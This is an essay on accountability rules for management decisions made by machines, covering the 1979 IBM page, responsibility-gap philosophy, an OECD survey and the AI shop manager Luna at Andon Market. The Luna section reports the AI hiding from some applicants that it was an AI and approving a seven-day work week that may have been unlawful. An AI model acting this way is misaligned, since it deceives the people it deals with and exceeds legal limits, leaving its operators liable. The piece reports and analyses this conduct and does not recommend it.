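# Accountability requirements and management decisions made by machines

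## The 1979 rule and what it would mean for it to bind

An accountability requirement for machines is a rule that reserves certain decisions for people because people can answer for them. The best-known version is a single page with two sentences, usually attributed to a 1979 internal training course at IBM. It states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision.

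The page became public as a photograph, which *Denial of Judgment and Responsibility* (2023), a blog post, traces to a Twitter message posted by @bumblebike on 17 February 2017. Willison (2025) pieced together most of the rest of its history in *A computer can never be held accountable*. @bumblebike said that the sheet came from internal training in 1979. Jonty Wareing, who had also looked into its origin, reported that someone had found it while going through their father's work papers. In December 2021 @bumblebike wrote that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019, along with most of their things, and that asking a retirees' club had not helped because almost nobody of the right age was left.

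Wareing also wrote to IBM's corporate archives. The archivist who replied had searched the collection several times without finding the presentation, and had little hope that another search would succeed with so little to go on. This is only weak evidence against the page's authenticity, because IBM's branch offices apparently often produced material that never went to the archive. The kind of document the page came from is also uncertain. *AI decision-making*, an article by Bonderud on IBM's website, opens with the two sentences and credits them to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979", but points to no document. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, an essay by the philosopher Trystan Goetze for the blog of the American Philosophical Association, describes the same page as a slide from a presentation.

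The surviving evidence is a photograph and one person's account of it. This evidence is consistent and plausible, but there is no second copy, named author or archive record to support it. The page is probably genuine IBM training material, but nothing shows that it was ever IBM policy or that any office followed it.

### Accountability, responsibility and liability

The photograph's caption in *Denial of Judgment and Responsibility* has "responsible" where the page has "accountable". The two words are easy to confuse. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, notes that French, German, Dutch, Japanese and other languages have no exact equivalent of "accountability" and do not separate it from responsibility. Even in English the word often means little more than good conduct. His later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue,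 a standard for praising or criticising officials, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which others can call someone to account. The IBM page makes sense only if "accountable" refers to the mechanism.

Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, defines that mechanism as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had the institutions of the European Union in mind, but the definition applies fairly easily to a workplace. A shop manager who dismisses an assistant is an actor. The forum might be the manager's superior, a court or a journalist. The account is the reasons the manager gives for the dismissal, and the judgement is the forum's view of whether those reasons were good enough. The actor can also be an organisation,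 so a court may ask the company that owns the shop, instead of the manager, to justify the dismissal.

Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who think the possibility of a sanction is essential, because without it the actor is only supplying information. The sanction need not be imposed, and it can be formal, such as a fine or a disciplinary measure, or informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. It may also come from someone other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman who exposes mismanagement usually cannot punish it and leaves that to parliament. The more recent *An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides the relation into much the same steps and adds that the consequences can be favourable.

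This definition excludes transparency and control, which are often taken for accountability. An employer could publish the formula its software uses to score staff, but if no forum had the job of examining it, nobody would have to answer for it. An employer can also control its scheduling software by reconfiguring it or switching it off, without anyone giving a forum an explanation. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several. It looks back at what an actor did, but it also affects conduct in advance, because actors who expect a bad verdict change what they do to avoid it. If an accountability requirement can improve decisions about workers, and not just apportion blame for them, it will do so largely through this anticipation.

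Responsibility links a person to an outcome. Goetze describes the standard philosophical view, on which someone is responsible for an outcome if they controlled the actions that caused it and were in a position to know what they were doing. A manager who quietly gives a disliked colleague the worst shifts meets both conditions. If no one ever asks about the rota, the manager is responsible but not accountable. When a machine causes harm and nobody meets both conditions, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

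Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm, repair it or be punished for it, and it can fall on a party that did nothing wrong. Goetze gives the example of manufacturers of hazardous materials, who can be liable for harm their products cause even when they are not at fault, and notes that the computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum proposed in the 1990s to treat software developers the same way. A party can also meet its liability without giving an account of what it did. For example, an employer can settle a dismissed worker's claim through its insurer without anyone in the firm ever explaining the dismissal.

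### Management decisions and three ways to automate them

A management decision exercises an organisation's authority over its people or resources, for example to hire, schedule, discipline or dismiss someone, or to set a budget. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a paper on corporate law, explains why owners hand this authority to managers. An owner could write down a rule for buying materials, such as buying at the lowest price before a certain date, but thousands of other factors can turn even a perfectly timed purchase into a loss, and a manager on the spot can adapt to them. Once the parameters of a decision are computable, however, delegating it to a manager is worth less, because the owners can work out the best choice themselves or have a machine do so continuously.

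If "management decision" in the 1979 rule means a decision that needs a manager's judgement, the category shrinks as software improves, and the rule forbids less each year without anyone having amended it. Defining the term by authority avoids this, because dismissing someone is then a management decision whether a manager deliberates over it or a formula determines it. Read literally, the rule would then also forbid a program to reorder printer paper, though hardly anyone objects to programs doing that. The serious disputes are about decisions that affect workers. The relevant term for these is algorithmic management, which means using software to do all or part of what human managers did in assigning, monitoring and evaluating work, and in rewarding or dismissing workers.

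Software can take part in such a decision to different degrees. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) treats automation as delegation by a human, who can be held accountable, to a computational process that humans designed. The human may delegate the thinking, the execution, or both. For decisions about workers, it helps to distinguish three arrangements: the machine advises, the machine proposes and a person approves, or the machine decides alone.

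A dismissal in San Francisco, which the press reported in August 2026, shows how they differ. Andon Labs runs a shop there, Andon Market, with an AI manager named Luna that is built on Anthropic's Claude models. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, Luna issued repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Both that headline and the one above Stan (2026), *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, attribute the whole decision to the machine. Stan also reports that Luna had lost track of a policy it had written and had to be reminded of it first.

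The same 17 late arrivals could have led to a dismissal in either of the other ways. If the software had only advised, it would have shown a human manager the attendance record, perhaps with a note that it was unusual. The manager would have heard the employee's reasons and chosen between a warning, a later shift and dismissal. If the software had decided alone, it would have counted the late arrivals, compared the total with a limit that somebody had set months before, dismissed the employee and sent the notice. No person would have looked at the case until after the employee had lost the job.

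A forum can ask different questions of different people depending on the arrangement. A manager who took advice from the machine has to give their own reasons for the decision. A person who approved the machine's proposal has to explain the approval, and may have little to offer beyond the proposal itself. If the machine decided alone, no person made a decision about this employee, so the forum has to turn to whoever chose the software, whoever set the limit, or the company as a whole.

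Large organisations posed this difficulty long before they had such software. Scholars call it the problem of many hands, and Bovens describes four ways a forum can deal with it. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, make the person at the top answer for everything, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each individual by what they contributed. Courts often treat the organisation as the actor, which spares them the search for the right individual. Bovens thinks the last approach is morally the most adequate, but it requires the forum to find out who did what.

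The arrangements can also be hard to tell apart in practice. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* gives the example of a woman who assesses job candidates with an AI tool. Nobody has trained her properly in its limitations, so she uses it on cases it does not suit, and her managers strongly encourage her to use it routinely. With different training, incentives and time limits, she would spend longer evaluating the candidates herself. Officially the tool assists her, but how much she decides depends on the working conditions her superiors have set.

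### When a requirement binds

A requirement binds when it makes an organisation act differently than it otherwise would. Compliance alone does not show this, because an employer whose managers already decide every dismissal themselves can comply with a ban on automated dismissal without changing anything. The IBM page names nobody to check whether its rule is followed and sets no penalty for ignoring it. Four conditions have to hold for a requirement of this kind to bind.

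To bind, the rule has to cover the case. A ban on dismissal by machine may not apply to an employer whose software stops offering shifts to people who arrive late, since nobody has formally lost a job. A ban on decisions made by a machine alone would not have applied to the dismissal at Andon Market, because people reviewed the recommendation.

Someone also has to be able to detect a breach. A dismissed employee receives a letter with a manager's name at the bottom, and the letter can look the same in all three arrangements. The employer normally holds the evidence that would distinguish them, such as the system's logs or the number of seconds the manager spent on the file.

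An employer that looks only at money will comply only if the chance of detection (*p*) multiplied by the penalty (*F*) exceeds the cost of compliance (*c*), or *p* × *F* > *c*. Suppose that a proper review of a dismissal takes $200 of a manager's time and that the penalty for skipping it is $5,000. If the authorities catch one breach in fifty, the expected penalty is $100 and skipping the review is cheaper. If they catch one in ten, the expected penalty is $500 and doing the review is cheaper. A large penalty can therefore achieve little where detection is rare.

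The consequences of breaking the rule can be legal or social. Courts or officials can enforce a legal rule with formal consequences such as fines, damages or an order to take the worker back. A social norm is a shared expectation about conduct that people uphold by approving and disapproving, so its consequences are informal, such as harm to an employer's reputation.

Finally, compliance has to alter how the organisation decides, and this condition can fail even when the other three hold. If a law requires a human decision for every dismissal, inspectors can check that one took place, and the fine is far above the cost of a manager's time, an employer can still comply by having a manager click "approve" on each recommendation. The software then determines who is dismissed exactly as it did before. The number of recommendations that managers overturn is useful but inconclusive evidence, because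 a manager might study every file carefully and find the software right each time. What happens to wrong recommendations is more telling. If the clock at the shop had been running fast on nine of those 17 mornings, a manager who expected to have to justify the dismissal would have had a reason to find that out before approving it.

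## Does it follow that a machine must not decide?

The IBM page gives one premise and one conclusion, and the conclusion does not follow from that premise alone. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. A computer can never be held accountable.
2. Only something that can be held accountable may make a management decision.
3. Therefore a computer must never make a management decision.

Line 2, which requires whoever makes a decision to be the one who answers for it, does not appear on the page. Readers supply it without noticing because human managers usually do both. For example, the manager who dismisses an assistant is also the one a court or a superior would question.

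A similar but weaker premise is that someone must be accountable for every management decision. This is easier to accept, because workers cannot challenge a decision that nobody has to explain. But it supports the ban only if no person is accountable when a computer decides. Anyone defending the 1979 rule therefore has to show either that this is the case or that whoever makes a decision must be the one accountable for it.

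### Answering for what others decide

The claim that whoever makes a decision must also be the one who answers for it conflicts with ordinary practice. If a delivery driver causes a crash at work, the employer usually has to answer for it, despite not having been the one driving. The driver can answer for it too, though, so animals are a closer comparison to machines. A dog cannot justify a bite, and its owner answers for it. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, notes that some writers use trained animals as a model for tracing a machine's actions back to people. Nobody would let a dog choose which employee to dismiss, but the reason is that the dog would choose badly, not that its owner could not answer for the choice.

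Companies answer for acts that no single person chose. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* opens with a ship that sinks on an approved but relatively risky route, after routine but sloppy maintenance. Defects in the vessel and the crew contribute, and on traditional accounts no individual or combination of individuals is fully responsible for the deaths. A court can still treat the company that owns the ship as the actor. A defender of the hidden premise might reply that a company acts through people, whom a forum can question. But a forum can also question the people in a company that uses a machine, because they bought the machine, configured it and switched it on.

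Parents also answer for conduct they neither controlled nor foresaw. Goetze points out that we expect them to apologise for what a child did, explain it and put it right, without blaming them as if they had done it themselves. Goetze calls the relation behind this duty "moral entanglement" and extends it to the people who build or deploy a decision system. They should explain its decisions, and if nobody can explain them, they should replace the system.

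In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal dealt with a company that tried to avoid responsibility for its software. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt looked on the airline's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. A chatbot there said that travellers who had already flown could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the page it linked to contradicted this. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the refund within a week and did not get it.

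Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this implied the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a commentary on the case, the Canadian lawyer Sookman (2024) treats the decision as reaffirming a well-established principle about organisations.

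This is a modest ruling from a small-claims tribunal, and it concerns false information given to a customer, not a decision about an employee. It also does not make the airline answerable for every error its software might make, because Rivers found Air Canada liable for failing to take reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate. Still, it shows that a court can hold a deployer liable while knowing little about the machine. Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it was, and the tribunal decided the case without learning why it had produced the false statement.

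### Matthias's responsibility gap

The other defense of the rule is that a machine's decision can leave nobody to answer for it. Matthias gave the classic version of this argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the standard view that responsibility requires control and knowledge. With ordinary machines, it is fairly easy to tell who meets these conditions. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, and an operator who relies on that specification takes over control and therefore responsibility. If the machine departs from the specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. For example, someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is to blame.

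Machines that learn upset this division. Matthias imagines an office tower whose elevators adapt to traffic. One day they leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the firm a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own parameters since installation. Better engineering would not have removed the problem either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

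He then describes how programmers lose control as their methods advance. They can read and correct a conventional program line by line. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, and a system that keeps learning in use keeps changing after testing. In genetic programming, where software evolves by variation and selection, a machine writes the program. An autonomous agent may also act where its maker cannot see it. Human supervision often does not solve the problem, because the machine may have more information than its supervisor or work too fast, and a firm that had to put an expert behind every machine would have little reason to buy them. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such systems, which he considers unrealistic, or face a growing class of harms for which it cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

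This is not enough to defend the 1979 rule. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising their dangers. An employer that hands dismissals to a system it knows to be wrong in 3% of cases is in a similar position. It can foresee that the system will wrong some workers, though not which ones. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because it is no guarantee against errors. But responsibility for taking a risk does not usually depend on knowing who the victim will be. A haulage firm that skips brake checks cannot excuse itself by saying it did not know whom its lorries would hit. The employer is therefore responsible for adopting the system, though it may be unable to give the worker concerned a reason for the individual result.

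Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) help to separate these two things in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that Matthias identified only one of the four, the culpability gap, in which everyone involved has a legitimate excuse and nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own decisions to one another, as when a doctor relies on an AI system and cannot tell a patient the reasons for the diagnosis. In a public accountability gap, public bodies cannot explain their decisions to citizens. This gap can open when discretion moves from the officials who handle cases to programmers and data analysts, often in private firms, whose work outsiders rarely see. In an active responsibility gap, the people who design or use a system do not regard preventing future harm as their job, or lack the ability or motivation to do it.

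Large bureaucracies produced these gaps before AI did, and none of them requires a machine that learns. They can also occur separately. A manager who ignored warnings about a scoring system may clearly be to blame for a wrongful dismissal, even if nobody can explain why the system scored the worker below a colleague. Or the software may just count late arrivals, which anyone can explain, and the error may come from a faulty clock that everyone had good reason to trust. For the 1979 rule, the failure to explain matters most, because accountability in Bovens's sense begins with an obligation to explain and justify.

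Damages do not make up for that failure. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue, establishing who pays does not settle who is responsible or how to prevent it from happening again, and some companies can easily afford any fine. For Moffatt the distinction hardly mattered, because the loss was only money and the tribunal restored it. A dismissed worker has more at stake. If the dismissal rests on a false attendance record, the worker needs to know about the record to correct it, and compensation without an explanation may leave it in place for the next employer to ask about.

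### Critics who deny the gap and one who welcomes it

Several philosophers think Matthias's problem is either familiar or unreal. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that AI may cause harm for which nobody is culpable. They point out that the same is true when some bridges and buildings collapse, and that society tolerates this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. On their view, people may use AI on similar terms, provided the risk of failure is as low as technologically feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes what is in dispute, namely that someone can set a standard of reasonable care for AI as engineers do for bridges. They also worry that engineers would end up deciding how much risk the public should accept.

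The comparison with bridges is weaker still for management decisions. Dismissing someone for misconduct involves a judgement about that person, unlike an injury from a bridge collapse. The worker can reasonably ask what the judgement is based on, even if the process has a very low error rate.

Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. In Danaher's summary of the argument, either the machine's action can be traced to a human, who is then responsible, or it cannot, and the demand for a responsible party has no proper target. This may be right about blame, but it does little for a worker whose employer has set up a process that leaves nobody to ask, because the worker is objecting to the employer's choice of that process.

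In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that the problem is too many responsible people. He holds that someone owes an answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. His example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. It would be callous of the driver to dismiss the death as nothing to do with him, and the parents are entitled to hear what happened. Kiener then replaces the driver with an AI system. The people who might owe an answer now include the engineers who wrote the control software, its testers, the compliance officers, the interface designers and the users.

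If Kiener is right, someone still owes an answer when a machine makes a decision. But that answer can be short. A driver who was not at fault may only need to say that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. Kiener expressly separates owing an answer from being able to give a detailed explanation. An employer who said the same about its software would acknowledge the worker's grievance without giving any grounds for the dismissal. In employment, then, many people can owe the worker an answer and the worker may still get few reasons for the decision.

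Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the debate corresponds to older disputes about responsibility, particularly about the significance of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. A workplace rule can leave those disputes unresolved. A court can require an employer to justify a dismissal without deciding whether anybody deserves resentment for it.

Danaher accepts that machines create responsibility gaps and argues that some of them are welcome. He bases this on tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves something wrong behind. For example, a doctor with one ventilator and two patients, aged 80 and 50, has a duty to each but can save only one. According to Danaher, people cope with such choices by persuading themselves that the choice was not tragic, by passing it to someone else, or by making it and living with the psychological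 burden. Passing the choice to another person only moves the burden, while passing it to a machine can reduce it, but only if people do not then insist on holding someone responsible. Danaher thinks that this is sometimes a good reason to accept a gap, and that some ways of designing machines make tragic choices harder.

Some management decisions fit Danaher's description. A manager who has to make one of two equally good employees redundant may face a real dilemma, and being spared it is worth something. Most disciplinary decisions are different, because a manager can investigate whether someone arrived late for 17 shifts and whether they had a good excuse. Delegating the decision also relieves the manager but leaves the employee with nobody to ask about it. Danaher's argument therefore gives an employer a reason to delegate a few painful choices, but not to withhold an explanation of how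 the machine made them.

### The Accountability Horizon theorem

In April 2026 a paper turned the responsibility gap into a mathematical claim. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, set out four conditions, or axioms, that any fair division of responsibility among individual people and machines should satisfy:

- **Attributability:** only those whose actions affected an outcome bear responsibility for it.
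- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share of responsibility exceeds the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given what they did and knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share exceeds some fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to the whole.

The theorem applies to groups in which people and machines influence each other in a loop. Each machine in the loop has an autonomy score between 0 and 1. The score is the product of two quantities: how often the machine acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let *a* be the lowest score among these machines and *n* the number of members in the smallest loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive that no member can foresee certain outcomes of the loop with a probability above 1 − *a*. By the foreseeability axiom no share can then exceed 1 − *a*, so all the shares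 together come to at most *n*(1 − *a*). Completeness requires them to add up to 1. The axioms therefore conflict whenever

*a* > 1 − 1/*n*.

They call this threshold the accountability horizon. For a loop of three it is about 0.667. If the least autonomous machine in such a loop scores 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility. Together they can bear at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Audits and oversight boards cannot change this, because they do not change the autonomy score. Transparency helps only to the extent that it makes the machine less independent.

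Most of the paper's examples do not meet the theorem's conditions. A hospital with five physicians and three AI agents scores 0.175 against a threshold of 0.667. A trading firm with ten people and eight agents scores 0.621, and passes the threshold only when Tibebu and Shemtaga raise the agents' autonomy. In a government office where officials review everything the AI drafts and nothing flows back to the machines, there is no loop, so the theorem does not apply however autonomous the machines are. The figures in these examples are invented, and the experiments used 3,000 randomly generated groups, so they test whether the formulas behave as derived but not whether real organisations resemble the model.

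Many arrangements for managing workers also lack the loop. Software that counts late arrivals and dismisses anyone who passes a fixed limit works in one direction, from the person who set the limit to the worker who loses the job. So does a system that recommends dismissals for a manager to approve, unless it adapts to the manager's responses. The theorem therefore does not cover the clearest case that the 1979 rule forbids, a machine that dismisses someone with no human involvement. A better candidate is delivery software that keeps adjusting its offers to the jobs a courier accepts, while the courier adjusts which jobs to accept based on the offers. That is a loop of two, with a threshold of 0.5, and software that sets its offers without anyone's approval could exceed it. Nobody knows whether it does, because the paper leaves measuring these scores in deployed systems to future work.

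The foreseeability axiom has a more basic difficulty. Suppose someone points a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded at another person, pulls the trigger and kills them. The shooter could foresee the death with a probability of only one in six, so the axiom limits the shooter's share of responsibility to a sixth. But nobody else caused the death, and completeness requires the shares to add up to 1. The axioms therefore conflict even without a machine or loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid such conflicts below their threshold by assuming that the members' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1, which is false in this case. The natural response is to give up the limit, since taking a grave risk can make someone fully responsible for the result.

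The model also includes only individual people and machines, not companies. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. Courts already reason this way when they treat an organisation as the actor. The theorem therefore supports a narrower warning about dividing responsibility among individuals. One escape that Tibebu and Shemtaga describe is to assign a share of responsibility to a human overseer who had no effect on the outcome. The shares then add up correctly, but this blames someone who could not have changed anything, which is also a risk for human reviewers in practice.

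### Whether a machine could answer for itself

The page's stated premise, that a computer can never be held accountable, has so far gone unchallenged. One test is how much of Bovens's definition a machine could satisfy, from giving explanations to facing consequences.

Machines have made most progress on explanation. The loan software that Goetze describes can process only the inputs it was built to receive, so an applicant cannot ask it for reasons or raise a point it has overlooked. An agent built on a language model, such as the one that manages Andon Market, can answer questions about a dismissal in full sentences, so a forum could question it and form a judgement. However, the reply may not accurately report what produced the recommendation, because a system that can write a plausible justification for one decision can usually write one for the opposite decision too. To check the reply,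 the forum would need logs and tests from the employer.

It is harder to make a machine face consequences. An employer can switch it off, retrain it or take away its authority to dismiss people, but this is control, not accountability. The threat of a sanction makes a manager more careful because the manager wants to keep the job. Developers can train a machine to avoid outputs that they penalise, and its behaviour may then look much like the manager's. But the care comes from the people who chose the penalties, and they are the ones a forum would need to influence.

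The law does not currently treat machines as punishable. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a paper on AI agents that hire people to commit crimes, Krook (2026) explains that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot have the guilty mind that many crimes require. Krook considers holding the agents themselves responsible but finds this unsatisfying on practical grounds. He would extend the liability of users, developers and the people the agents hire.

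These obstacles may not be permanent. Companies also have no mind and no body to imprison, and the law made them legal persons anyway. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) proposes five criteria for holding machines responsible in a purely legal sense, without asking whether they have minds. The philosopher Christian List, whose work Danaher cites, compares some AI systems to group agents such as companies and thinks they could bear a form of moral and legal responsibility. But a fine on a company affects shareholders and managers, who mind losing money and can change how the company behaves. If the law gave a dismissal program a bank account and fined it, the money would have come from its owner, and the fine would matter only because the owner minded paying it. "Never" is too strong as a prediction about law, but the premise holds for machines in 2026, since they can supply part of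 an account but cannot bear the consequences in a way that makes a sanction effective.

### The strongest version of the rule

The stated premise is therefore true for now, and the hidden one is false, because people and companies regularly answer for decisions that they did not make. The weaker premise, that someone must be accountable for every management decision, survives. So does part of the worry about gaps: an organisation can be liable for a machine's decision and still be unable to give reasons for it. Together they support a different rule:

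*An organisation must not let a machine make a management decision unless the organisation can explain and justify that decision to the person affected, a named person has the power to change it, and a forum can impose consequences if the justification fails.*

This rule is close to a requirement that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call tracing, which they take from earlier work on "meaningful human control". Tracing requires that, for each relevant action of a system, at least one person involved in its design or use understands what the system can and cannot do, and is aware that others may legitimately hold them responsible for it. The rule above adds the power to reverse the decision, because a person who understands the system but cannot reverse its decision is of limited use to someone who has lost a job.

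The revised rule would, for example, let an employer use software to issue a warning after a set number of late arrivals, which the 1979 page forbids. The employer would have to be able to produce the attendance record, defend the limit and withdraw the warning if the clock was wrong. The rule would also forbid some decisions that the page allows, such as a manager signing a dismissal because of a low, unexplained score. The manager has formally made the decision, but cannot justify it to the worker any better than the software could.

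Someone may object to management by machine because they believe a worker is owed the judgement of another human being, however good the reasons the employer can give afterwards. This objection is about respect and would stand even if machines could be held accountable, so the IBM argument neither supports nor refutes it.

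## What machines already decide about workers

Software that manages people is now common, though most of it is far simpler than the AI agent at Andon Market. The best figures come from an employer survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), described in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025).

### The OECD employer survey

The researchers questioned more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about 15 uses of software. In four of these, the software instructs workers, for example by allocating shifts or assigning clients. In seven, it monitors them by tracking things such as working speed, location or the tone of their calls. In the other four, it evaluates them by setting targets, keeping a leaderboard, rewarding good performance or sanctioning poor performance. A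 firm counts as an adopter if it has software for any of the 15.

This definition includes software that only collects data about workers, even if it doesn't use AI, so an electronic time clock could qualify. This breadth partly explains the high totals in the OECD brief on the results. The table shows the percentage of managers whose firms provide each kind of tool.

| | Any tool | Instruction | Monitoring | Evaluation |
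|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90 | about 90 | about 90 | about 90 |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79 | 69 | 67 | 35 |
| Japan | 40 | 25 | 32 | 11 |

American firms also use more of these tools at once. More than three-quarters of the American managers reported at least ten of the 15, while most Japanese firms that had adopted any used only one type. The four European countries have similar overall rates, from 76% in Italy to 81% in France, but differ more on evaluation, with 27% in Italy and 40% in France.

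Outside the United States, adoption falls as the consequences for workers become more serious. Across all six countries, 23% of managers reported software that rewards good performance, and 14% reported software that sanctions poor performance. The OECD suggests regulation, the attitudes of firms and workers, and negotiation between them as possible reasons. If regulation is the main reason, some accountability requirements may already be limiting what firms do. But the figure for sanctions could also be low because firms never wanted to automate them, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

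Among managers who use such tools, 28% said it was unclear who would be accountable for a wrong decision. This was the most common concern, just ahead of being unable to follow the software's logic and poor protection of workers' health, both at 27%. Nearly two-thirds had at least one concern. A worker who wanted to challenge a decision would often start with one of these managers, and if the manager doesn't know who is accountable, the worker is unlikely to find out easily. It is only mildly reassuring that the other 72% didn't report this concern, since some of them may never have had to deal with a serious mistake.

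Nearly 90% of managers also said that their firm had at least one measure to govern the software, such as guidelines, audits or a complaint channel. Evidently a firm can have such measures and still leave its managers unsure who is accountable. The OECD calls for more research into whether the measures work. The Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC) points out that 63% of firms claim to use one of these measures, consulting workers about the software, but that they mostly consult managers.

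The survey counts tools, so it does not show directly whether the software advises, proposes or decides. Software that "sanctions" poor performance might flag a worker to a supervisor or cut a bonus automatically. The managers' answers offer some indirect evidence. Of those using these tools, 60% said the tools improved their decisions, which they attributed to better information, greater speed and more autonomy. A manager whose software made the decisions would be unlikely to report more autonomy, so these answers are more consistent with software that advises managers than with software that replaces them. But managers have a reason to describe themselves as in charge, and all of them answered before February 2025, when agents that could run a shop were not yet in use.

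### Points, quotas and overrides

A simple points count can come closer to deciding a dismissal than a sophisticated model that only gives advice. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the retailer Target would introduce a points system for its shop and warehouse workers that September. A worker gets a quarter of a point for arriving more than eight minutes late without an excuse, one point for missing a shift without a manager's approval, and three for missing one without telling anyone. A worker who reaches 12 points is dismissed.

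Whoever set Target's point values decided that one unannounced absence is as bad as 12 late arrivals, and that 48 late arrivals are enough to fire someone. The Andon Market employee who was late 17 times would have had at most 4.25 points for lateness at Target. If a Target manager can choose not to fire a worker who reaches 12 points, the count is only advice. If not, the people who wrote the policy made the decision before the worker was ever late, and the local manager can't justify it beyond explaining how the points added up.

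Amazon's warehouse in Baltimore is the best-known example of a firm automating dismissals. In 2019 The Verge reported on a letter from an Amazon lawyer to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that investigates unfair labour practices. According to the letter, Amazon's system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors. Amazon had dismissed roughly 300 workers at the warehouse for low productivity in about a year. The company responded to the report by saying that supervisors could override the system.

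Both statements can be true, and together they describe a system between one that only proposes dismissals and one that decides them alone. If a supervisor is too busy to look at the file, the worker keeps the job where dismissals need approval, but loses it where they take effect unless overridden. The power to override shows that a person could have stopped a dismissal, but not that anyone considered it. Judging how much the supervisors decided would require knowing how often they used the power and whether they used it for workers with good excuses.

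The letter also shows that a company can benefit from saying that no person was involved. The worker in that case claimed that Amazon had dismissed them for activity that labour law protects. If supervisors had no input, they could not have acted out of hostility to that activity. The public, however, is more reassured to hear that supervisors can step in. Amazon as a company could be made to answer for the dismissal whether or not supervisors were involved, and did so before the Board. It is harder to say which individual could have been made to answer, because the supervisors had not chosen the dismissals and the people who set the productivity quotas had probably never heard of the workers concerned.

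### Hiring and scheduling at Andon Market

Much more is known about how Luna manages Andon Market, because Andon Labs runs the shop as an experiment and publishes what happens. The company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* gives the rent as $7,500 a month. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. The shop opened on 1 April 2026. Luna monitors it through security cameras and communicates by email and telephone.

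Andon Labs, not Luna, is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. An article in Fortune (2026) quotes the company's promise that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", followed by the words "For now." The company imposed this accountability requirement on itself and can drop it at any time.

The promise did not cover job applicants. Luna advertised the posts, interviewed applicants by telephone and offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. It rejected computer science students because they had no retail experience. It sometimes disclosed that it was an AI only when an applicant asked, on the grounds that disclosure would confuse candidates and put off good ones. Luna therefore made hiring decisions almost alone. Applicants could in principle have asked Andon Labs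 to justify a rejection, but those who did not know that a machine had rejected them had little reason to ask.

Luna seems to have handled the rota in much the same way. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in Luna's name, describes dozens of decisions a day, including staff schedules, most of them made without human input. Luna refers a question to what it calls the Board when it runs into a constraint. A language model's description of its own independence is weak evidence, but one reported scheduling decision is consistent with it. TechFeed's Japanese summary of an article by The Decoder reports that Luna approved a seven-day working week that may have broken California labour law. As the employer, Andon Labs would be liable for any breach.

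### How the dismissal came about

Before hiring anyone, Luna wrote a staff handbook. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. No person had to choose these numbers, though Andon Labs could have changed them.

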